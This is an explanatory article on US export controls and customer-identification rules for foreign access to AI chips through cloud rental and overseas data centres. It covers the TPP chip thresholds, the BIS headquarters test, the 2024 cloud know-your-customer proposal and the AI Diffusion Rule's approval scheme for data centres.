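# Export-control and customer-identity rules for foreign access to cloud compute and data centres

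## How chips are rented across borders and why export controls did not clearly cover it

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods may go to which countries, buyers and uses. The United States has used them since October 2022 to keep the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China, and since 2023 to keep them out of other countries under a US arms embargo. These chips run in data centres, and their owners often rent them out over a network. A company in Beijing that cannot lawfully receive a chip may therefore be able to use an identical one in Malaysia, either by renting it or through a subsidiary that owns the data centre. American regulators have responded with limits on who may buy chips abroad and with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a supplier establishes who its customer is, who owns that customer and what the customer will do with the product.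 Most of these rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

### How companies buy computing power

Compute means computing power, here mainly that of specialised AI chips. The simplest way to get it is to own the chips. A company buys servers, usually with eight chips each, and puts them in its own building or in one where it pays for floor space, power and cooling. It can run what it likes on them and later move or resell them.

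A company can also lease a whole data centre. An operator buys the chips and runs the site, and a single tenant rents all the capacity for several years, sometimes signing before construction starts. The operator owns the hardware, but the tenant can use it day to day much as an owner would.

Smaller users rent by the hour. The customer logs in over the internet, starts a server with as many chips as it wants and runs its own software there. This is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Some customers buy from a reseller, which buys capacity in bulk from data centre operators and sells it under its own name. The operator contracts with the reseller and may never learn who the final user is.

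Leasing, hourly rental and resale are all forms of remote access, in which the user works on chips in someone else's data centre and never receives them. For a government that wants to control the chips, this has an advantage over a sale. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that nobody can recall an exported chip, whereas a provider can cut off a tenant at any time and can see how much compute each customer uses. The amount of compute does not by itself show what the customer is using it for. Renting also has a drawback for the customer. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a study of how Chinese AI laboratories got hold of restricted chips, notes that cloud services rarely let a customer tune the network between the chips.

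### What American export law controls

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which regulate movements of "items", meaning physical goods, software and technology. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) quote the two main definitions. An export is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. The EAR also cover in-country transfers, which are changes in who uses an item or what it is used for within one foreign country. BIS reads this term broadly and counts even handing a machine to another firm for repair or storage.

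For some movements, the sender needs a licence, which is permission from BIS. The requirement can depend on the item and its destination, the identity of the recipient, or the intended use. A requirement based on intended use is called an end-use control. BIS often announces in advance how it will treat applications, for instance with a presumption of approval or denial.

The EAR cover all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and foreign goods that contain enough American content. Under the foreign direct product rule, which Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains for newcomers, BIS can also claim jurisdiction over some goods made entirely abroad with no American content, because their makers used American designs, design software or equipment. A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes to Nvidia's design and ships straight to Malaysia can therefore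 need an American licence.

Many of the duties depend on what the sender knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will be. Sellers may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. They must also resolve any warning signs, known as red flags, before going ahead. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance with examples from this trade, such as a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling for the chips it is ordering, or a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

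The EAR sort countries into groups, and the most relevant here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It consists of China, Russia, Iran and 19 others (National Law Review, 2026). Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately.

### Measuring a chip

BIS decides which chips to control largely by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers

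A multiply-accumulate operation, the step neural networks repeat most, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number, so an operation on longer, more precise numbers adds more to a chip's score.

Take the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. On 16-bit numbers its peak is about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second:

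TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

On 8-bit numbers the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, and the result is the same.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which set the measure's present form, placed any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more in the most strictly controlled class. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls in the class if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could get the same computing power by ordering more small chips. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it falls in the strict class. If its area were 600 square millimetres, its density would be 3.3, putting it in a lower class of chips that exporters could in 2023 send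 even to China if they notified BIS and it did not object.

BIS adds up the TPP of each chip in a group to get the group's aggregate TPP. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656, and it takes 758 H100s to exceed the 12 million trigger in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access. TPP is a rate, so it measures how large a cluster someone is using but not how long they use it.

### Why BIS treated computing capacity as a service

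BIS (2009) decided how the EAR treats rented computing long before AI chips were a policy issue. A company had asked how the rules applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, in which a program runs across a loose group of scattered machines. BIS replied on 13 January 2009 in an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to the facts a company describes. It said that providing computational capacity was a service and was not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS therefore had no item whose movement it could license. If the provider also sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals and technical help, those would be exports.

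The company had also asked about the results that customers usually download from rented machines, which can include controlled technical data. BIS reasoned that the provider is not the exporter because the user gets the main benefit of the download. A user abroad is not the exporter either, because the EAR reserve the word for a person in the United States, so on those facts the download has no exporter. BIS then concluded that a provider has no duty to ask about its customers' nationality, and this conclusion mattered most in practice.

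The opinion still left BIS some control over remote computing. An American who knows that a service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, needs a licence even if the EAR do not otherwise cover the service. BIS also confirmed that it could restrict who uses a computer as a condition of allowing its export. One licence exception, which permits exports without an individual licence, let exporters send powerful computers abroad provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. Those conditions also applied if a computer's new owner sold computing time on it. But BIS dropped them where a cloud system spread each customer's work over many machines and nobody could tell which customer was using which machine.

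Later BIS opinions extended the same logic. In 2011, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS decided that a cloud provider needs no export licence for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it found that letting customers use software in the cloud, without downloading it, does not export the software. The firm cautions that each opinion addressed one company's facts and that BIS never meant them as general rules for the cloud.

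The core of the 2009 reasoning does not depend on scale. If renting out one processor for an afternoon sends no item to the customer, neither does renting out ten thousand H100s for three months. To control the larger rental, BIS had to find another basis, in the purpose of the work or the earlier shipment of the chips.

BIS turned to what the chips would be used for in a policy statement of 13 May 2025, which it presented as an update to its earlier opinions. BIS (2025) warned that a licence may be needed when a supplier knows that a data centre will use controlled chips to train an AI model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning extended to chips already abroad, since switching them to such training could be an in-country transfer. This narrowed the 2009 position without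 reversing it. The warning still did not cover a cloud company renting to a Chinese developer of commercial chatbots with no sign of a military customer. Whether BIS has the statutory power to license remote access as such remains in dispute.

### The headquarters test

The October 2022 controls depended on destination, requiring a licence to send advanced chips to China or Macau. In its 2023 rule, BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and were using and operating data centres outside China that ran on them. In response, from 17 November 2023, the rule required a licence to send controlled chips to nearly any country if the seller knew they were destined for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or one whose ultimate parent was headquartered there. Such a company is a restricted company, wherever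 its own offices are.

A firm headquartered in Shenzhen might have a subsidiary in Singapore that orders 1,000 H100s for a data centre there. Before November 2023, the chip controls did not apply to such an order because the chips were going to Singapore. Afterwards, a seller who knew about the parent needed a licence, even if the subsidiary was a Singaporean company with Singaporean managers.

If Singaporean investors instead own the data centre company and the Shenzhen firm is only its biggest customer, the buyer of the chips passes the test. The Shenzhen firm receives no chips, and under the 2009 reasoning it is buying a service.

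One could argue that chips bought to serve the Shenzhen firm are "destined for" it, and National Law Review reports that in November 2026 BIS adopted a reading of this kind and held that it had been the law since 2023. BIS's 2023 statements fit that reading poorly. The agency gave a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located outside China as an example of what it was targeting. When a commenter warned that Chinese users could send their work to rented computers in other countries, possibly including the United States, BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate. In the same rule it asked cloud companies what further requirements might be feasible, which it would have had less reason to do if it thought its rules already covered rentals.

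In January 2025, BIS moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing scheme, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that scheme (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, 2026). Exporters could not be sure whether the test still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that it had applied throughout. BIS added that, for those chips, a seller's ignorance of the parent company was no defence, because the provision it had moved the test into had no knowledge condition. Data centres that already held such chips without a proper licence could keep using them until further notice.

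### The routes open to a barred company

Chinese companies could legally import advanced chips until the 2022 controls, and *Whack-a-Chip* describes how companies stockpiled Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, once they saw restrictions coming. Since then, imports have needed a licence. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial, which BIS relaxed in January 2026 to case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the class of Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100. A company that cannot get a licence can import the chips only by smuggling them, often through third countries.

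A company can own chips abroad through a subsidiary. The headquarters test formally closed this route in November 2023, but its effectiveness depends on how much the seller knows about the buyer's ownership. BIS evidently had doubts about this, since it asked the public how to define a company's headquarters and whether sellers could get the facts they needed.

Chinese companies can also rent chips through cloud providers. *Whack-a-Chip* cites a *Financial Times* report that iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese AI companies under US sanctions, used A100 chips through a cloud company called AI-Galaxy, so neither had to take delivery of the chips. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), Chinese companies could rent capacity outside China until the rule of November 2026, even though controls already covered direct shipments and sales to their foreign subsidiaries.

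### The case for closing the routes, and the cost

BIS justifies its chip controls on military grounds. In 2023 it wrote that advanced chips and supercomputers help China develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that AI models trained on them could improve military planning and logistics, target recognition, hypersonic missile guidance and cyber attacks. Its 2025 policy statement added military intelligence. None of these uses requires possession of the chip. A model trained on rented hardware in Johor Bahru works as well as one trained in Shanghai, so if the argument justifies a ban on sales, it seems to justify some limit on rentals. The argument's weakness is that the same chips also train translation software and shopping recommendations, and the evidence BIS set out in 2023 concerned China's military ambitions much more than what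 particular buyers did with their chips. A control based on where customers are headquartered therefore stops many harmless customers in order to stop a few dangerous ones, which BIS accepts because it cannot easily tell them apart.

The main objection to the controls is that the United States loses sales and influence while China gets its compute elsewhere. One member of Congress forwarded to BIS a constituent's warning that overly broad controls would hurt American industry and that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. The commenter who raised cloud rental said that without a multilateral control, other countries could sell China time on their own supercomputers. The objection is stronger for rentals because a Chinese developer renting Nvidia chips pays for American technology and builds its software around it, while the hardware stays outside China and the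 provider can cut off access. A developer barred from renting has more reason to buy Chinese chips, which Washington cannot cut off in this way. How much this matters depends on how good the Chinese substitutes are and how many of them Chinese factories can make, and a shortage of substitutes strengthens the case for the controls. BIS replied that it was also concerned about controls that only the United States imposes, and pointed to changes that limited its controls to a more precise list of products.

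## The 2024 proposal to make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers

On 29 January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would require every American company that rents out servers to identify its foreign customers. BIS had concluded in 2009 that rented computing was a service outside the EAR, and the proposal did not change that. The proposal relied instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate transactions with foreigners. Under that law, BIS did not need to show that anything had been exported. BIS has not put the rule into force.

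### From hackers to AI training

President Obama declared the national emergency over foreign cyber attacks in April 2015. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump issued Executive Order 13984, *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, which extended the response to foreign hackers' use of American IaaS. O'Brien (2021), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, called the gap the order addressed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

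BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which proposed the rule, describes how hackers rent an American server, use it to steal data or attack infrastructure, and move to another before investigators catch up. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are, so a court order may not identify them. The 2021 order told the Secretary of Commerce to propose identity checks, and it authorised "special measures" to cut off abusers. The department asked the public for ideas in September 2021 and received 21 comments.

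President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, a general order on AI, added to the scheme by requiring cloud companies to report foreigners who used their servers to train large AI models that could help with hacking. It also required them to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) link the order to the same 2015 emergency.

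By then the chip controls were a year old, and lawyers saw a second purpose in the rule. Sidley's *New Know-Your-Customer and Reporting Rules Proposed for Cloud Providers* notes that the proposal does not mention China but appears to target Chinese companies' ability to lease chips they could not buy. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* goes further, suggesting that the rule could end China's remote access to controlled chips. The proposal would have let the government do this only in limited circumstances, because identifying customers does not in itself block their access.

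### Which companies the proposal covered

The proposal covered any "U.S. IaaS provider", meaning any American person or company offering IaaS, including resellers. American companies' foreign branches counted, but their foreign subsidiaries did not. Commenters had argued that including subsidiaries would exceed the 2021 order, and BIS agreed. This left a large gap for chip controls. If an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary rented H100s in its local data centre to a Beijing developer, the subsidiary would have had no duty to check the developer's identity. A Malaysian company with no American owner would have had no such duty either.

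The proposal defined IaaS very broadly. The definition included free trials, virtual servers (slices of a shared machine) and whole machines rented to one customer. BIS also counted content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers, and proxy services, which relay a user's traffic. It excluded domain name registration. The identity checks had no minimum amount of compute, so a foreign student renting a small server for a hobby website would have gone through the same process as a company renting a thousand H100s.

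### The Customer Identification Program

Each provider would have to write and run a Customer Identification Program, a set of procedures for establishing who its customers are. The programme could vary with the provider's size, services and risks, but BIS set a minimum. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the draft regulation. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to obtain:

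- the customer's name, address and the places from which it would use the service, and for a company also the jurisdiction under whose law it was formed;
- the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which anyone used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access.

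The provider could collect the last item only after the account opened, so it would also keep an ongoing log of its foreign customers' visits.

Providers would have to identify a customer's beneficial owners as well as the company that signed the contract. A beneficial owner was an individual who either exercised "substantial control" over the customer or owned at least 25 per cent of it. This guards against a hacker hiding behind a shell company, but it is poorly suited to enforcing the chip controls, which depend on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. A subsidiary in Singapore, for example, might belong to a listed company in Shenzhen in which no individual holds 25 per cent. The provider would record a Singaporean business and the names of whoever controlled it, but would not have to record the parent's headquarters.

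The provider would then have to verify the data, using documents, other methods such as database checks, or both, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. Its programme would also have to set out what to do when verification failed, including when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted or closely monitored use during further checks, and when to close an existing account. The provider would keep its records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

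The draft required providers to verify only foreign customers. But a provider cannot know that a customer is American without asking, and the draft required reasonable diligence about anyone who claimed to be American. BIS therefore expected providers to collect the basic data from every prospective customer.

Each provider would certify to the Commerce Department once a year that it had reviewed and updated its programme. It would also report how it checked identities and detected attacks, how many customers it had, how many foreign accounts remained unverified, and who its foreign resellers were. Customers' names would stay with the provider until investigators asked for them.

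A provider could be exempted from most of these requirements by running an approved programme to deter abuse. The provider would watch for red flags, which in this proposal meant signs of malicious cyber activity, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. When deciding on exemptions, the Secretary would give credit for cooperating with law enforcement and joining an industry consortium to share data. An exempt provider would still have to report AI training.

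### A foreign customer behind a reseller

Suppose a software company in Singapore wants to rent servers from a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which buys capacity from an American cloud company. An engineer in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of the software company, a Singaporean fund owns 20 per cent, and a hired chief executive runs it.

The American company may deal with the reseller only if the reseller has a written customer-identification programme that meets the minimum US requirements. The company must notify the Commerce Department of that programme before it starts supplying the reseller.

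When the software company applies, the reseller collects the required data and asks about ownership. The engineer is a beneficial owner because of the 60 per cent stake. The chief executive probably is too, by having "substantial control", although BIS was still asking the public what that term should mean. The fund is not, because its 20 per cent stake is too small and it is not an individual. The reseller verifies the company and both people, keeps the records and opens the account. The engineer's Chinese nationality or residence does not prevent this, because the proposal barred nobody by default.

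If the American company saw evidence that the reseller was skipping these checks, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The proposal would thus enforce an American rule in Malaysia through a private contract, with the American company bearing the legal risk. The company could be fined $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

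A year later, the software company decides to train a large AI model on the rented servers. If the reseller knows that the model is of the kind the proposal covers, it has 15 days to report this to the American company, which must report to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the transaction. The department does not routinely learn the customer's name until it receives this report.

### Reports on AI training

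The training report would identify the customer and its owners and describe the training job, including the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of AI chip and the security around the finished model. It would also list any breaches in the previous four years that had exposed the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or source code. "Knowledge" had the same meaning as in the EAR, so a provider could not avoid reporting by deliberately ignoring obvious signs. However, providers often cannot see what a customer is running.

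BIS gave examples of arrangements that would have to be reported. In one, an American company invests in a foreign one, partly in the form of credits for the American company's cloud, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a covered model. In another, a training job is not reportable at first but becomes so when the developers change their methods or discover that the model is more capable than they expected.

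The definition of a covered model was the weak part of the scheme. A model had to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model", or have other "technical parameters of concern", and have capabilities that could aid hacking. The draft's list of such capabilities ranged from finding software flaws to generating disinformation. A model would meet the definition if it satisfied technical conditions that BIS would publish later, so companies could not comment usefully on the threshold. Until the Secretary set other conditions, Executive Order 14110 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak of 10^20 operations per second. At 16-bit precision, that cluster would need about 100,000 H100s, and at full speed it would take 11 or 12 days to reach 10^26 operations. This threshold would have exempted nearly everyone, but BIS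 did not write it into the proposed regulation.

The duty would have applied to customers from every foreign country, so an American cloud company would have had to report a French laboratory's training plans to the US government just as it would a Chinese one's. BIS could have asked for more information, but the reporting section gave it no power to stop the training.

### Special measures

Under the special measures, the Secretary could forbid American providers to open or keep accounts for a particular foreign person, or impose conditions on those accounts, after finding that the person had a pattern of obtaining or reselling American IaaS for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary could apply the same measures to foreign persons in an entire country if a significant number of people there were obtaining or reselling it for that purpose.

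Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and weigh the harm to American providers and to legitimate business. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. The notice is inconsistent about when a measure would become binding. BIS's explanation gives 30 days after publication, but the draft regulation gives providers at least 180 days. A hacker who can replace a server within hours could move before either date, so the measures suited persistent offenders better than single attacks.

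For chip policy, the trigger mattered more than the delay. A Chinese company that rented thousands of H100s from an American provider to train a commercial chatbot, and carried out no cyberattacks, would have given the Secretary no grounds to act against it. A ban on accounts for everyone in China would have covered the company, but it required a finding about hacking from China and would not have covered a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule could therefore have only indirectly stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips.

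### Comparison with banks and with Egan and Heim

The scheme borrowed much of its design from American banking law. After the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, regulators required banks to run Customer Identification Programs with the same "reasonable belief" standard. Banks also identify people who own 25 per cent or more of a corporate customer. The scheme's special measures resemble a power in the same Act that lets the Treasury restrict American banks' dealings with foreign banks or countries it considers a serious money-laundering concern.

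The proposal was in some ways milder than the rules for banks. Banks must check Americans as well as foreigners, collect an identification number such as a passport or taxpayer number, and keep identity records for five years after an account closes. BIS left out national identification numbers because commenters persuaded it that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Banks must also report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, whereas BIS only asked whether cloud companies should pass on red flags.

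Bank-style identity checks are less suited to stopping hackers than money launderers. A launderer needs a lasting account that other banks will deal with, but a hacker may need a server for only one day, so a stolen identity has to survive only that long. Training a large model takes weeks or months and costs a great deal, and a false identity is harder to maintain for that long. Identity checks should therefore work better against model training, the use that the 2023 order added, than against hacking, which prompted the 2021 order.

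Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had built their own proposal around the second use. Their *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in the same month as Executive Order 14110, also took banking as its model, but proposed checks only above a threshold of compute. The government would set the threshold with industry and adjust it as technology advanced, so that the checks covered only developers of the most capable models. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers, and the US government would try to persuade other countries to adopt the same scheme. Egan and Heim proposed it partly to close the gap in the chip controls.

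A threshold of that kind would have exempted the student with the hobby website, but it would have been useless against hackers, who seldom need much compute. BIS had to carry out both orders and did so in one proposed rule, which applied checks designed for hackers to every foreign customer and added a report for the few who trained large models. For the narrower aim of keeping advanced compute from adversary states, Egan and Heim's design looks better, because it would have concentrated the checks on customers who use large amounts of compute.

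### The objections

In its 2024 notice, BIS summarised and answered the 2021 comments. Some commenters had said that identity checks would not work because skilled hackers know how to evade them. BIS did not dispute this, but it proposed letting providers adapt their methods to their own risks and asked for further suggestions. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accepted the proposal's goal but argued that its solutions would be ineffective.

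Most commenters in 2021 expected compliance to be expensive. BIS assumed that a manager would need 80 hours to write a programme, costing $9,440, and 20 minutes to check each new account, costing $39. Adding the estimates for learning the rule, checking accounts, updating the programme and certifying it gives a first-year cost of about $22,000 to $93,000 per company, excluding any work on foreign resellers. BIS put the number of affected companies between 25 and 1,837. The upper figure includes every American telecommunications reseller, most of which do not resell cloud services.

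These estimates depend on each company opening only 100 to 1,000 covered accounts a year. At BIS's figure of $39 per check, a cloud company that opened a million foreign accounts would spend $39 million. Checks also cost the most relative to revenue for the cheapest services, since a customer who pays $5 a month takes about eight months to bring in $39.

Commenters asked how the scheme would fit with the European Union's and California's data protection laws. BIS replied that it had tried to keep the rule consistent with such obligations, because the information requested was either not protected by the law or covered by an exemption. It did not specify in that reply which data fell into which group. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, still had "grave concerns" that the rule would likely harm internet companies, users around the world who value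 the privacy of their information, and ultimately American national security. The logs of every foreign customer's access times would also be an attractive target for the hackers the rule was meant to catch.

Commenters also warned that foreign customers would move to cloud companies based in other countries because they feared special measures. BIS responded by requiring the Secretary to consider competitive harm before imposing such measures, but this did not address customers who might leave because of the identity checks themselves. BIS's exemption for foreign subsidiaries may have done more to keep those customers, while weakening the rule.

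*Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, by Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took a position between BIS and its critics. It called the identification requirement an important step despite its limitations, but recommended that BIS hold back the AI training reports until allies had adopted matching rules, and explain those provisions more clearly. The distinction is persuasive because an identity check is a small burden on an honest customer, while a report on an unreleased model gives a developer a commercial reason to rent in a country that does not require one. American agencies normally answer comments when they issue a final rule, and BIS has not issued one, so the comments on the 2024 proposal have had no formal reply.

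### Where the proposal stands

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and in March 2025 AGORA still listed the rule as proposed. By then, the rule had lost part of its legal basis, because Executive Order 14148 had revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. A presidential notice of 24 March 2026 continuing the 2015 emergency (Federal Register, 2026) records this revocation. It also lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures taken under the emergency and does not mention any revocation of it.

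The 2021 order therefore still stands and still authorises identity checks, exemptions and special measures. The order that required the AI training report has been revoked. The position of resellers is less clear, because the revoked order contained the explicit duty to make foreign resellers check identities, but the 2021 order also refers to verifying a "sub-lessee".

The public record suggests that Commerce has neither finalised nor withdrawn the proposal. Twice a year, federal departments publish an agenda of the rules they are working on. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* summarises the Commerce Department's 2025 agenda, and its *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* covers 2026. Neither summary lists the customer identification rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. This omission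 is weak evidence because the firm selects rules that affect trade, although it did include a 2025 plan to restrict cloud services supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's control, which concerned the sellers of cloud services rather than the buyers.

*Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) still called for cloud companies to verify their users and report them to the government, and noted that the Trump and Biden administrations had both proposed this. BIS's November 2026 rule instead makes chip suppliers ask foreign data centres how they screen their customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The rule does not revive the 2024 proposal, so American companies renting out servers in the US still have no general federal duty to verify their foreign customers' identities.

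## The AI Diffusion Rule and pre-approved data centres

The customer-identification proposal covered American cloud companies but not foreign companies that own their data centres. Those foreign companies still need American chips, and in September 2024 BIS began using that need to set terms for them. It announced that a foreign data centre could become a validated end user (VEU), which means that the US government approves it in advance and exporters may then ship to it without a licence for each transaction. In January 2025 BIS made these approvals part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger scheme that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. BIS never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026.

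### What a data centre had to disclose

BIS already ran a VEU programme for companies in China and India, which covered Samsung's memory-chip factory in Xi'an. The rule in Federal Register (2024) opened the programme on 2 October 2024 to data centres in any country for which controlled chips needed an export licence, except D:5 countries.

Much of the application concerned customers. Unless a law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented it, the applicant had to list its current and potential customers. It also had to describe how much compute each intended use required. Cloud providers had to explain how they set up tenants' accounts and controlled their access. Unlike the customer-identification proposal, the scheme would routinely give American officials customers' names, and would do so before they decided whether to approve the data centre.

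The applicant also had to disclose its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, any business with government or military organisations, and any dealings with companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. For each site, it had to describe the guards and monitoring, the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in, the network's design and suppliers, and its plans for handling a breach. It also had to submit a separate plan for keeping Chinese-made equipment and Chinese vendors out of the data centre.

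A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy judged the applications, and the host country's government had to give the US government assurances about safe use of the technology. The committee could attach conditions to an approval. BIS's examples included barring people who work for countries of concern and denying those countries and their companies computing power above a set threshold. The 2009 advisory opinion had not ruled out such conditions.

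Approved data centres would report twice a year on their chip inventory, their customers and how each customer used the compute, and would have to let American officials inspect the site. In return, according to BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), they would get predictable deliveries without needing multiple individual licences. BIS expected about ten applications.

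The scheme was voluntary and its only reward was relief from licensing, so it was useless as a check on data centres in countries where chips needed no licence. BIS did not generally require licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil until November 2026, so in 2024 a data centre in Johor Bahru had nothing to gain by handing over its customer list.

### Three groups of countries

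The AI Diffusion Rule removed that limitation by requiring a licence to export the most strictly controlled class of chips, which includes the H100, to any country unless an exception applied. The exceptions depended on where the buyer was located and where its ultimate parent had its headquarters. BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text.

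The allied group was the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A buyer both located and headquartered in the group could receive chips without a licence after signing a certificate promising not to pass them to companies from outside the group without permission, and not to use them to train the most advanced AI models for such companies. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

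BIS kept its presumption of denial for the D:5 countries and Macau, and for companies headquartered there. All countries outside these and the allied group were in a middle group, which included Poland, Switzerland, India, Singapore and Brazil. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the allied group.

A buyer in the middle group could get chips in several ways, each with its own limit:

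| Route | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million per buyer per calendar year | 1,699 |
| Ordinary licence, under the country cap | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | about 49,900 |
| Country cap after government assurances | up to 1.58 billion per country for 2025–2027 | about 99,800 |
| National approval | per company and country: 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
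| Universal approval | no fixed number; shares of the company's total | depends on the company |

The low-volume exception would have covered most universities, hospitals and small firms. BIS counted all deliveries to the same ultimate parent together, so a company could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The buyer certified that it was within the limit, and exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Restricted companies could not use the exception. But the certificate contained nothing specific about renting out the chips, so a Malaysian company could have bought 1,699 H100s a year and rented them to a developer in Shenzhen, if doing so broke none of BIS's other end-use rules.

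Larger purchases needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the licensed total for the country reached its cap, and would then deny further applications. India and Iceland had the same cap. Chips that had arrived before 2025 and low-volume orders did not count towards it. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips for companies with their own approval did not count either. Governments that gave assurances to Washington could have their caps raised by up to 100 per cent.

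### Universal and national approvals

The rule split data-centre approvals into two kinds. A company headquartered in the allied group could apply for a universal approval, which let it build data centres anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its strictly controlled computing power, measured in TPP across the corporate group, in the United States and the other allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

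A national approval covered one country, and companies headquartered anywhere except a D:5 country or Macau could apply. Unlike holders of universal approvals, these companies had to give BIS their customer lists. They also had to show they could verify that the chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, since the delay would be longer if a chip had been moved far away.

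Both approvals came with much more specific security conditions than those of 2024. Data centres had to meet the US government's standard for its own sensitive cloud systems, have guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and have no windows in the server areas. Companies had to notify Washington of joint ventures with restricted companies and report nearly any stake those companies held in them. They also had to end any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from restricted companies, so a middle-group company that wanted hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips had to give up Huawei's advanced chips.

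### The limits applied to one company

Larch, an imaginary American cloud company, owns 400,000 H100s and holds a universal approval. It must keep at least 200,000 of them in the United States and at least 300,000 in the allied group as a whole. The other 100,000 can go to the middle group, but no country there can have more than 28,000, so Larch needs at least four countries to use its full allowance.

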